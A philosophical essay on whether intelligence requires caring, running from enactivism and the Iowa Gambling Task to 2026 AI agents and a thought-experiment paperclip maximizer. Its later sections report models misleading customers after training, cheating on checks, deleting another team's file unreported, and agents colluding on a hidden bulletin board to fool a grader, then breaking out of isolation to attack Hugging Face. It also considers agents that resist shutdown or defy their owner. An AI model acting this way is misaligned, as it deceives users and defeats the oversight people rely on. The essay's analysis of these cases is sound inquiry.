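Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo belong to the *enactivist* school, which holds that mattering begins with life. An organism constantly rebuilds itself from materials it takes in, a process enactivists call *autopoiesis*, and it dies if the process stops. Sugar is food only for an organism that can use it. Unlike the drinks machine in Panama, a bacterium therefore has its own standard of good and bad, which comes from how it exists and not from an owner or designer.

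Being alive is all or nothing, but an organism can be doing somewhat badly while still alive. Di Paolo therefore argued that it must also register that it is approaching its limits and act to get away from them. A thermostat does neither, and it can work perfectly after ten years in a drawer.

This is a convincing explanation of why a bacterium has a stake in sugar, but a less convincing one of everything people care about. Addicts ruin the bodies that are supposed to be the source of their concerns, and people sometimes die for a cause. Di Paolo's view that habits can also sustain themselves offers a reply. Each repetition makes the next more likely, and the habit disappears if nobody repeats it. An addiction would then be a habit that keeps itself going while harming the body. But if a habit can thrive or die out depending on conditions, some pattern of activity in a computer might too.

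Even some defenders of a biological view allow for this. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as granting that robots could have real needs for energy and for keeping their bodies intact, though not autopoiesis. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that a draining battery, a damaged sensor or an irreversible failure could give a machine a stake, provided that its control system depends on them. A chatbot that merely writes about its fear of being switched off would not meet that condition.

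Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, including the biologist Michael Levin, go much further in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022). They treat care as a matter of degree that runs from single cells to machines. They define *stress* as the gap between a system's present state and its best state, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find ways of relieving it. They compare systems by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it over a short period. A dog has wider concerns, but it probably can't care about something that will happen two months from now and 100 miles away. Human goals can reach beyond a human lifetime.

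In machine learning, a *loss function* measures the distance between a network's output and the desired output, and training reduces it. Doctor and colleagues regard loss, like negative reward, as the counterpart of stress. Their scale is useful for comparing very different systems, but it counts any gap between an actual and a target state as stress, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 is under stress. On the same scale, a machine that planned to turn distant planets into paperclips over a million years would care far more widely than any dog.

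They also note that most artificial systems depend on people to maintain them, and suggest that one might treat the machine and its maintainer as a single system. This is a large concession to the enactivists. If a power failure stops a factory's computer, the factory's owners lose money, but it isn't obvious that the computer loses anything.

### Giving a network a need

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven tried to give a neural network that recognized handwritten digits something at stake. In most such experiments, a wrong answer only lowers the score. Here the digits affected the network's *learning rate*, which determines how much its connections change after each example. The digits 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and 5 to 9 could raise it.

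At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program chose whether to let the current digit change the network's learning rate. If the network read the image as an 8, for example, the change would raise the rate from its starting value of 0.005 to 0.0055. The program trained one simulated copy of the network on recent images at the higher rate and another at the existing rate, then kept the rate that produced the more accurate copy.

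The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping labels. After one swap, every picture of a 0 counted as a nine and every picture of a 9 as a zero, so their effects on the learning rate also switched. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and another whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times.

When no labels changed, the constant network was the most accurate, but the needy network came close and stayed close up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network did little better than guessing, while the needy network kept improving. But in tests that alternated stable and unstable periods, the needy network raised its learning rate when labels began to change and hardly lowered it afterwards.

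Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to giving the network "skin in the game". The experiment doesn't establish this, because when the labels keep changing, a program that can adjust its learning rate ought to beat one that can't. A fairer test would have compared the network with a program that made the same adjustments without needing digits to do so. The researchers acknowledge that they also didn't compare it with standard methods for adapting the learning rate.

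Another problem with the network's supposed vulnerability is that, in the pseudocode, the learning rate depends on how the network classifies a digit, even if the classification is wrong. If it misclassifies a 3 as an 8 and accepts it, its learning rate still goes up, whereas an animal that eats a poisonous berry is harmed even if it mistook the berry for an edible one.

Man's later work with Naoto Yoshida, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), gave agents a simpler need, for food. It simulated two agents whose energy was either high or low. One agent controlled all the food and could eat it or pass it to the other. At every step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low. The program measured need with a quantity called *drive*, about 0.05 when energy was high and 3 when it was low, and rewarded the agent for reducing it.

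An agent with only its own drive to reduce rarely shared, and telling it when its partner was hungry made no difference. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

If the agent is well fed and its partner is hungry, the drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.55. Feeding the partner lowers it to about 0.08. Without the extra term, the drive is 0.05 whether or not the agent shares, so sharing gains the agent nothing and risks leaving it hungry.

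Somebody chose the factor of 0.5, just as somebody chose the value of a stamp in the planner's utility function, and the agent's behaviour followed from that choice. The simulation also ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row, but the selfish agent didn't learn to share from this alone, because its reward didn't count the ending as a loss. So stopping a program is not enough to give it a stake in continuing.

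In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose making artificial agents mortal in a stricter sense than in ordinary training, where an agent that dies in a game starts again. Their agents would have sensors and limbs that can wear out, and could enter states from which they never recover. The researchers admit that such an agent might resist being shut down, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. The proposal rests mainly on theory. Building such an agent would make a machine's stake more like an animal's, but would not show that the machine felt anything.

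Solms and colleagues are trying to create an agent that feels. The agent has three simulated needs, and they say, citing Haugeland, that they designed it to "give a damn". They argue that a language model suffers no consequences when it makes something up, while their agent comes closer to destruction if it misjudges how to meet a need. The agent has no direct access to its simulated body, so it must infer its needs from limited signals. It then decides which need is most pressing, based partly on how confident it is that it can meet each one.

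They base their argument that such an agent could feel on what feelings do. A feeling marks a condition as good or bad for the individual. Feelings also differ in kind because different conditions need different remedies, and someone who is suffocating won't be helped by the cooling down that relieves overheating. People notice only the most urgent ones, so a lecturer with a full bladder may not notice it until the lecture ends. Solms and colleagues hold that this is what feelings are, so a system in which all of it happens has feelings.

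They consider testing whether the agent would keep returning to a place where it received misleading signals that its needs were being met, much as zebrafish return to where they were given cocaine. They predict that it would, but they report no results. They also admit that a machine with a faulty sensor and no feelings could behave the same way, so they base their argument on the mechanism. A sceptic can accept that the mechanism does everything they describe and still ask why the agent should feel pain. The agent has at least a simulated stake, but whether it would feel anything depends on a controversial theory of consciousness.

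### "They won't want to"

In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), Boden argued that robots would not take over the world. She doubted that they would be intelligent enough, and she thought they wouldn't want to, because "they don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do." *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (The New York Times, 2025) quotes her as writing elsewhere that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling."

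Boden may well have been right that a computer that beats a champion isn't pleased, and that one that ran a country would take no pleasure in power. But her conclusion requires more than this. Machines already want things if wanting only means being directed at a goal. If it means feeling a desire, a machine can still do a great deal without wanting to, as chess programs do in every game. In either sense, a lack of feeling doesn't prevent a machine from taking control of something that would help it reach its goal.

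She answered this herself in the same interview, saying that machines trying to solve the problems we give them "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". A post on the blog Conscious Entities, replying to her lecture on the subject, describes a hypothetical self-driving car that avoids collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. The car wouldn't have to hate other drivers, or care about collisions in any sense except directedness.

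Harvey (2024) instead concludes from machines' lack of motives that if they are merely tools, perhaps people alone are to blame for any harm they do. That may be right about blame, but an uncaring machine can still do harm. Bostrom was concerned with what such machines would do. In a note to *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that a machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns.

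The objection to the optimizer has the same weakness as Boden's argument. It works only if one kind of caring is both necessary for intelligence and missing from every optimizer. Directedness is plausibly necessary, but an optimizer has it. An optimizer may well lack feeling, but someone would still have to show that intelligence requires feeling. Having a stake is a poor candidate because engineers might be able to give an optimizer one.

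### Could anyone build a machine that cares?

Haugeland thought a computer could not care about anything, because he believed it could never question its highest-priority program. Dreyfus did not rule out a caring computer in principle, but he expected nobody would ever model a human body well enough to make one.

Mark Okrent, a philosopher who also starts from Heidegger, thinks Heidegger's ideas leave the matter open. He separates the question of what it is to think from the question of which things think. On his reading of Heidegger, a thinking being acts for the sake of ends and uses things as they should be used. Someone may successfully use a hammer as a paperweight, but that isn't its proper use, which social practice determines. A program can specify only what a machine *will* do, not what it *should* do, so thinking can't consist in running a program.

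It doesn't follow that a machine running a program can't think. A list of inks and fibres doesn't explain what a banknote is, yet some pieces of printed paper are banknotes. Similarly, a computer might be correctly described both as following its program and as using hammers the way people should. Dreyfus would need a further argument to show that one thing can't fit both descriptions, and Okrent finds none in Heidegger.

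Okrent sees no way to find out except trying to build such a machine. That might show whether a computer can take part in human practices, but not whether it feels anything, since Okrent finds no argument in Heidegger that thinking requires consciousness. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, replying to Boden in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, thinks a machine might have some form of subjective experience but doesn't know how anyone would verify it.

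## Whether a system that does not care can be generally competent

The claim that ability depends on caring is easier to test than most of what Haugeland and Dreyfus said, because people can check a machine's work even though nobody knows how to check whether it feels anything.

Dreyfus allowed that a machine without concerns could do well where somebody had settled in advance what can matter, as in a bet that depends only on the horses' past results. If the rest of his argument is right, such a machine should fail where nobody has done this, such as in running a business or finding a fault in unfamiliar software. More memory or training should not fix this, because the machine would still lack whatever makes one fact stand out from the others.

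The test assumes, as Lemelin and Mitchell both do, that today's AI systems have no concerns of their own.

### Patients who know better and choose badly

Some people seem to have lost part of their concern for consequences while keeping their intelligence. *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes an accountant called EVR. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour and with it much of his ventromedial frontal cortex, the low, central area behind the forehead. He still scored in the top few per cent on intelligence tests, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, going through each one's seating plan, menu and atmosphere, and still not reach a decision.

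EVR is the best human evidence for Dreyfus's view. He could find any number of facts about restaurants, but none led him to a decision. According to *Emotion-based learning*, other patients with similar brain damage often have normal intelligence but repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships and business deals, and they don't seem to learn from the results.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*, brought this kind of failure into the laboratory with a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with 2,000 dollars of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a loss. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review that covers the game, gives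 the net results for each ten cards:

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | 100 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Total losses in ten cards | 1,250 dollars | 250 dollars |
| Net result of ten cards | −250 dollars | +250 dollars |

Someone who drew only from A and B would lose 2,500 dollars over the whole game, more than the starting stake. Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D, but the patients kept returning to A and B.

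Bechara and colleagues reversed the game to test whether the patients found big wins irresistible or didn't mind losing. Each card now brought an immediate loss, and the gains came later. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* explains that healthy players again learned which decks were better, while the patients again preferred the worse ones. A craving for big wins can't explain this result. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, whether good or bad.

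Antonio Damasio, who had also worked on EVR's case, explained these results with the *somatic marker hypothesis*, according to which past outcomes leave bodily feelings that steer us away from a bad option when we next consider it. Healthy players begin to sweat very slightly before they draw from a risky deck, but *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* notes that the patients do not. In a 1997 study, Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players started to avoid the bad decks before they could say why. Some of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, as if the knowledge didn't matter to them.

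Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players were relying on feelings at all. Bechara's team had asked open-ended questions about what players knew and felt. Maia and McClelland instead used a more precise questionnaire, described in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*. Players rated each deck, gave their reasons, and estimated the deck's average result and how many losses to expect in ten draws. Those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so they may just have learned the odds.

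Maia and McClelland suggested another explanation for the patients. Deck B costs nothing until the ninth card, so every player has good reason to like it at first and must later change their mind. Damage to this part of the brain makes it hard to reverse a learned preference. Fellows and Farah (2005) tested the idea by reordering the cards so that losses came early in the bad decks, and the patients then did about as well as healthy people.

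*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that Damasio's defenders reply that somatic markers needn't be unconscious or replace reasoning. This is a fair answer to the questionnaire, since a player can know the odds and also feel uneasy, but it doesn't answer Fellows and Farah, whose patients played well without having regained any feelings. The game is also a poor test for this injury, since *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that damage to several other brain regions lowers scores too.

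A very simple program can play the game. Suppose it keeps an estimate $V$ of what each deck pays, and after each card moves the estimate part of the way towards the result $x$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(x - V).$$

In decks B and D, one card in each set of ten carries the whole loss. If the program's estimate for deck B is 100 dollars and it draws the bad card, it wins 100 and loses 1,250, so $x$ is −1,150. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate falls by 125 to −25. The bad card in deck D lowers an estimate of 50 only to 25, so the program now ranks D above B. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate would equal the result of the last card, and one ordinary draw from deck B would bring it back to 100. The patients play rather like this second version, because they choose mostly by the latest outcomes. Neither version feels anything, but the one with $\alpha = 0.1$ plays well.

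EVR's everyday decisions were much harder than those in a card game, because nobody scored each one. His case makes it plausible that people depend on feelings to stop deliberating and act. But it is evidence about what happens when a brain that normally uses feelings loses them. Other systems may not need feelings at all, just as diesel engines run without the spark plugs that petrol engines need. To learn whether competence requires feelings, we have to study systems that were built without them.

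### What AI agents could do by the end of 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and respond to the results. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the testing organization METR, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

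Such tasks require an agent to work out what is relevant. Suppose an online shop charges a few customers the wrong amount. The cause could be a tax table, a rounding rule or a change another team made last month, somewhere in a million lines of code. The agent can't examine every combination of lines, so it has to guess where to look, notice something odd and follow it up, much as Taylor's bettor has to notice the news about the jockey's mother.

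Mathematics provides more striking examples. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each point must be given a colour, and each link between two points has a rule by which the colour of one determines the colour of the other. According to the conjecture, if P and NP differ, no efficient method can always tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where hardly any can. It follows that for many practical problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving the problems exactly. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new.

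A program can check such a proof line by line, but checking doesn't show which lines to try. If each of 30 steps offered only ten sensible moves, there would be $10^{30}$ possible sequences, far too many to search. The conjecture also doesn't show which of the thousands of known theorems will help, and the useful ones can come from an unexpected field. Another OpenAI model had refuted a different conjecture in May, one that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in the plane can be one unit apart, and Quanta Magazine reports that it used ideas from a distant field.

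In August the company announced solutions to ten more open problems. One concerns games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. If they can't be certain of winning a game, their chance of winning many copies of it played at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student, and that he feels the importance of several of the other questions "in my bones". Caring may well have kept him working on the problem, but the model solved it without caring.

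In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed. The announced successes therefore don't show how reliable the model is. But Dreyfus's argument implies that a system that doesn't care couldn't do this kind of work at all, so one success counts against the argument more than many failures support it.

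A better objection is that people chose the problems. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post (2026) that it is a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them. They also decide which questions are worth asking, and caring may matter most in mathematics when they make that choice. But an optimizer already has a final goal, so it needs to investigate only the questions whose answers would help it reach that goal. A model that proves a long theorem already does something similar when it chooses which smaller results to prove on the way.

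### Where the agents still fail

Mathematics and programming suit machines because a proof checker or a set of tests can check whether the work succeeded. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, and that in real research it often isn't. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

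*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more precise test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a way of training language models. The goal was to match a method that people had recently published and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results.

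Agents have trouble with ordinary office work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These failures are roughly where Dreyfus would have expected them. Someone who sets out to invent a training method has no list of promising ideas and no test that shows at every step whether they are getting closer. But other explanations fit equally well. Researchers spend years finding out which ideas tend to fail, and much of what they learn is never published. Epoch AI also chose a human method that was a published success, and most human researchers, given the same budget and vague instruction, would probably not have matched it either.

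The stronger prediction was that the failures would persist however much the makers improved the system. So far there is little sign of this. The raincoat sentence, the Winograd puzzles and day-long programming tasks each seemed for a while to need something that machines lacked. Defenders of the prediction can always name another unsolved task, but they need to explain beforehand why that task requires caring when the others didn't.

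### Relevance borrowed from people who care

A more promising defence is to accept that language models succeed, but attribute their success to the people who wrote the enormous amounts of text they learn from. Those people cared about things. They wrote about the jockey's grief because grief matters, and left out the colour of his socks. On this view, any sense of relevance the model has is borrowed from these writers, just as a printed sentence gets its meaning from the person who wrote it.

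The way these models learn makes the idea credible. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. If a story says, "His mother had died that morning, and he rode", a model whose prediction doesn't take the death into account will assign too high a probability to "brilliantly" and too low a probability to "badly". Training corrects the error by adjusting the model's connections. Over billions of sentences, the model's predictions come to depend on whatever the writers thought made a difference.

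Borrowing would also explain a peculiar kind of mistake. Psychologists tell children about a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and ask what someone who has only seen the outside will think is in it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent. The model often still answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn. People rarely write that you can see into a transparent bag, because readers already know it. When other researchers spelled out such facts, many of the errors disappeared.

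If models get their sense of what is relevant from human writing, they should be good at picking out what people find worth mentioning and worse at picking out what people notice but don't mention. Their weakness in office work and research, where much knowledge is unwritten, fits this prediction.

Borrowed human judgment explains less well how a model could connect Erdős's problem with a distant field. If nobody had written that the field was relevant, the model had no such judgment to borrow. A defender of this explanation could say that the model borrowed something more general, such as mathematicians' taste for certain kinds of analogy. But once a system can correctly apply that taste to a case those mathematicians never considered, having learned it from them no longer limits what the system can do with it.

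A system can also learn what is relevant from sources other than text. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. It was given the rules, but it learned which legal moves were important from winning and losing. Developers now train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check. A model trained this way can learn from the outcomes that a certain trick is relevant, whether or not anyone ever cared about it.

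So the reply supports the historical claim that perhaps no machine could have become generally competent in our world unless people who cared had first filled it with books, tools and instructions. That dependence would not protect anybody from an optimizer now, because those materials already exist.

### Guessing and overstating

Defenders can also point to how AI systems behave when the truth is inconvenient. Haugeland thought that a real scientist insists on getting things right, and Smith thought that judgment involves caring about the difference between appearance and reality. We might expect a system that didn't care to say whatever worked.

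Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this. Harry Frankfurt, in addition to his work on addicts, wrote a famous essay that defines bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't bother. Liang and colleagues turned the distinction into a number:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

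Here $p$ is the probability the model gives a statement when the researchers pose it as a multiple-choice question, which they treat as the model's belief. The value of $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, $r$ is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it calls the first and third true and the others false, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs, so $r$ is 0 and the index is 1.

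The researchers used the index in a simulated shop. A customer asked an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The assistant had private information that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or might have it. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Here, the ratings rewarded answers that satisfied the customer immediately.

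| What the assistant knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. The customers' ratings also improved, although the assistants' half-truths now led them to make worse purchases. Liang and colleagues found that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting what it believed, but not much more confused about the products. Their word "uncommitted" is close to Haugeland's vocabulary.

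But the result doesn't fit his view well, because the untrained model had no more at stake than the trained one and made unsupported claims about a quarter as often. A lack of caring common to both can't explain that difference. The reward explains it, and a salesman on commission might well change in the same direction. The experiment used small models that were already old in 2025, so it is better evidence of what this sort of training can do than of how often current models mislead people.

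Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions and, of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, measures the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Its reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from October and November 2026, give rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

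How a test is marked can change how often test-takers guess. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing can only raise the score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Even students who care a great deal about their subject guess on the first kind of test. A model trained on the first kind will presumably guess more than one trained on the second, even if neither model cares about anything.

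### Cheating

An agent cheats when it satisfies a check without doing the job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone.

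The cheating rates go from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are uncertain (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates. Models from a single company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

If one missing capacity lay behind both guessing and cheating, the models that do one should tend to do the other. The few models for which both figures are available suggest the opposite:

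| | Guesses when it doesn't know | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 11% (Carbon), 4% (Argon) | 8.0% to 19.5% |

Three rows are too few to establish a pattern, but the model that guesses the most also cheats the least. That is hard to reconcile with a general indifference to getting things right. We would expect it if each company had worked harder on a different fault.

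How often the same model cheats also depends on its instructions and on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents believed that passing the visible tests was enough and had seen nobody else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% did. On a new problem without examples, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had earlier seen cheating accepted and 32% for those that hadn't. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

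Rates that change with training, instructions and the behaviour of others look much more like the result of a disposition, which developers can strengthen or weaken, than of a missing capacity. A missing capacity doesn't normally respond to instructions. Telling a colour-blind man to look harder, for example, won't help him distinguish red from green.

Haugeland's defenders have a good answer to this, which is that the instability is a symptom of not caring. Somebody who cared about doing the job properly would not start cheating because a colleague had got away with it. And a model that cheats in 0.8% of cases may be like the scientist who works only for her salary, reliable as long as her training and circumstances make her so. That may be true, and low rates don't show that a model cares. But people also cheat more when they see others do it, and nobody concludes that they lack the capacity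 to care. A stable disposition to check its work and admit ignorance would give a machine most of the practical benefits of commitment, wherever that disposition came from.

Cheating is also odd evidence of incompetence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents took a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that marked the test. Agents in the test also broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The designers had certainly not listed the bulletin board or Hugging Face among the relevant facts, but the agents found both while pursuing a score.

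## Whether caring limits what can be cared about

The record of AI agents counts against the claim that competence requires caring. But if Haugeland and Dreyfus were right that nothing can be intelligent unless something matters to it, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would have to care about something, though perhaps only about paperclips.

### Something must matter, but what?

The form of caring is that something matters to a being, and its content is what matters. If $M(a,x)$ means that $x$ matters to $a$, then the claim that every intelligent being cares about something is

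$$\forall a\,\exists x\; M(a,x).$$

The claim that some one thing matters to all of them is

$$\exists x\,\forall a\; M(a,x).$$

This doesn't follow, just as the fact that everybody has a birthday doesn't give everybody the same birthday.

"Matters" also has to mean "matters for its own sake", because a paperclip maximizer already cares about wire, electricity and its customers' mood as means to making paperclips. To rule out such a machine, someone would have to show that every intelligent being must care about something else as an end, or that nobody can care about paperclips as an end.

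### A committed paperclip maker

We can imagine a being that cares about paperclips as seriously as Haugeland could ask. It pursues them for their own sake, approves of its own devotion and grieves when a warehouse full of them burns down. It throws away any clip it makes that doesn't spring back, even if no customer would notice, because it doesn't consider a bent wire that can't hold paper to be a paperclip.

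One evening the maker's scales put the day's output at 10,000 clips, but the camera over the conveyor has counted 9,400. The maker would like the scales to be right, but it stops the line and weighs a hundred clips separately. It finds that the camera's count was right and that each clip is about 6% too heavy because the wire is too thick.

| What Haugeland or Dreyfus required | Does the maker have it? |
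|---|---|
| A sense of self that can be hurt | Yes, a bad batch shames it |
| Concerns that make some facts relevant | Yes |
| Human needs, a human body and a human upbringing | No |
| Insistence that theory and observation agree | Yes |
| Readiness to give up a theory that keeps failing | Yes |
| The ability to tell what one ought to do from what one is told to do | At least in part |

The only requirement the maker clearly fails is having human needs, a human body and a human upbringing, and Dreyfus's argument for that requirement was about humanlike intelligence.

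It is harder to judge whether the maker meets the last requirement. If the factory's owner orders it to switch to staples, it refuses, at some risk to itself, because it thinks it ought to make paperclips. Haugeland might reply that this is not a real "ought". But in Haugeland and Pagondiotis, he describes the ability as deciding who one is, and that description places no condition on who one decides to be. He might also ask whether the maker could ever decide against paperclips, which is a separate question.

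Many stamp collectors prefer stamps that nobody will ever stick on a letter, so it seems possible to care about paperclips that nobody will use, though some readers will feel otherwise. The paperclip maker is stranger than a collector mainly because it cares about nothing else.

### Cartels and charities

On Rousse's account, caring can go with a bad or pointless aim. He thinks drug cartels care as much as charities do. He also holds that people and projects matter to us in the first place because we care, and that values grow out of caring. If so, no earlier values could limit what people come to care about.

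Caring doesn't by itself supply accountability, autonomy, reciprocity or non-domination, so Rousse adds them as requirements for caring to be ethical. They make people answerable to the claims of others when they pursue their own concerns. Members of a cartel may meet some of these requirements among themselves, by keeping their promises and accounting for missing money, but not towards the farmers they threaten. The paperclip maker would violate them by stripping the wire from a town's telephone network.

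His example shows that caring can be wicked, but not that it can be about anything at all. People in a cartel want money, standing and safety for their families, and the charity's doctors would understand all of that. Someone could therefore accept the cartel as an example of caring and still reject the paperclip maker. The most likely grounds for rejecting it are a commitment to truth, a concern for one's own continuation, and dependence on other people, because the arguments that intelligence requires caring already rely on all three.

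### Truth for the sake of paperclips

Haugeland held that nobody can think about anything without insisting on getting it right. From this one might argue:

1. Every intelligent being insists on getting things right.
2. Whoever insists on this values truth for its own sake.
3. So truth is one of the final goals of every intelligent being.

The maker with its scales is a counterexample to line 2. It wants the right count, and any other knowledge, only for the sake of making paperclips. Suppose an experiment on magnetism would use up the wire for 1,000 clips and has a 1% chance of leading to an improvement worth 50,000 clips. The expected gain is only 500 clips, so the maker doesn't run the experiment, though a physicist who wanted to know the result for its own sake might.

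Suppose someone offers a million paperclips to anyone who sincerely believes the earth is flat. The paperclip maker would look for a way to believe it, while a being that valued truth for its own sake would at least hesitate. Haugeland could say that anyone open to such an offer was never committed to truth. But he would then have to explain why being open to such an offer tomorrow would prevent the maker from thinking about wire today.

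Brown's *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities* explains the French philosopher Vincent Descombes's objection to single-minded reasoners. Descombes imagines a Nazi university rector who thinks both roles require him to serve the party. He has misunderstood the job of rector, which is to promote research and education. Descombes thinks people with a single objective are irrational in this way, because they impose it on practices that have other ends. By the same reasoning, a machine that does physics only to make paperclips misunderstands physics, because making paperclips is not the purpose of physics.

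Brown replies that a rector could know he was a bad rector but think it more important to be a good Nazi. That would be wicked, but Descombes has not shown that it would be a mistake in reasoning. The maker could likewise know what physics is for and use it for something else. It would also do physics far better than the Nazi does his job as rector, because errors in physics would make it waste wire.

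Even a being that valued truth for its own sake might not be honest. A spy, for example, takes great care to find out the facts and then lies about them.

If line 2 were true after all, the orthogonality thesis would need a small amendment to say that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal that *included* accuracy. This would rule out a pure paperclip maximizer but allow a being that wanted both paperclips and an accurate picture of the universe. Such a being might use even more of the earth's metal, because it would also want to build telescopes.

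### A being that can perish

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian study of machine learning, connects care with vulnerability, as the enactivists do. It treats a zebra's mortality as essential to how the animal deals with its surroundings, whereas a machine only calculates. If things can matter only to a being that can perish, perhaps every such being must want to survive for its own sake. In that case, an intelligent being could never have a goal that required its own destruction.

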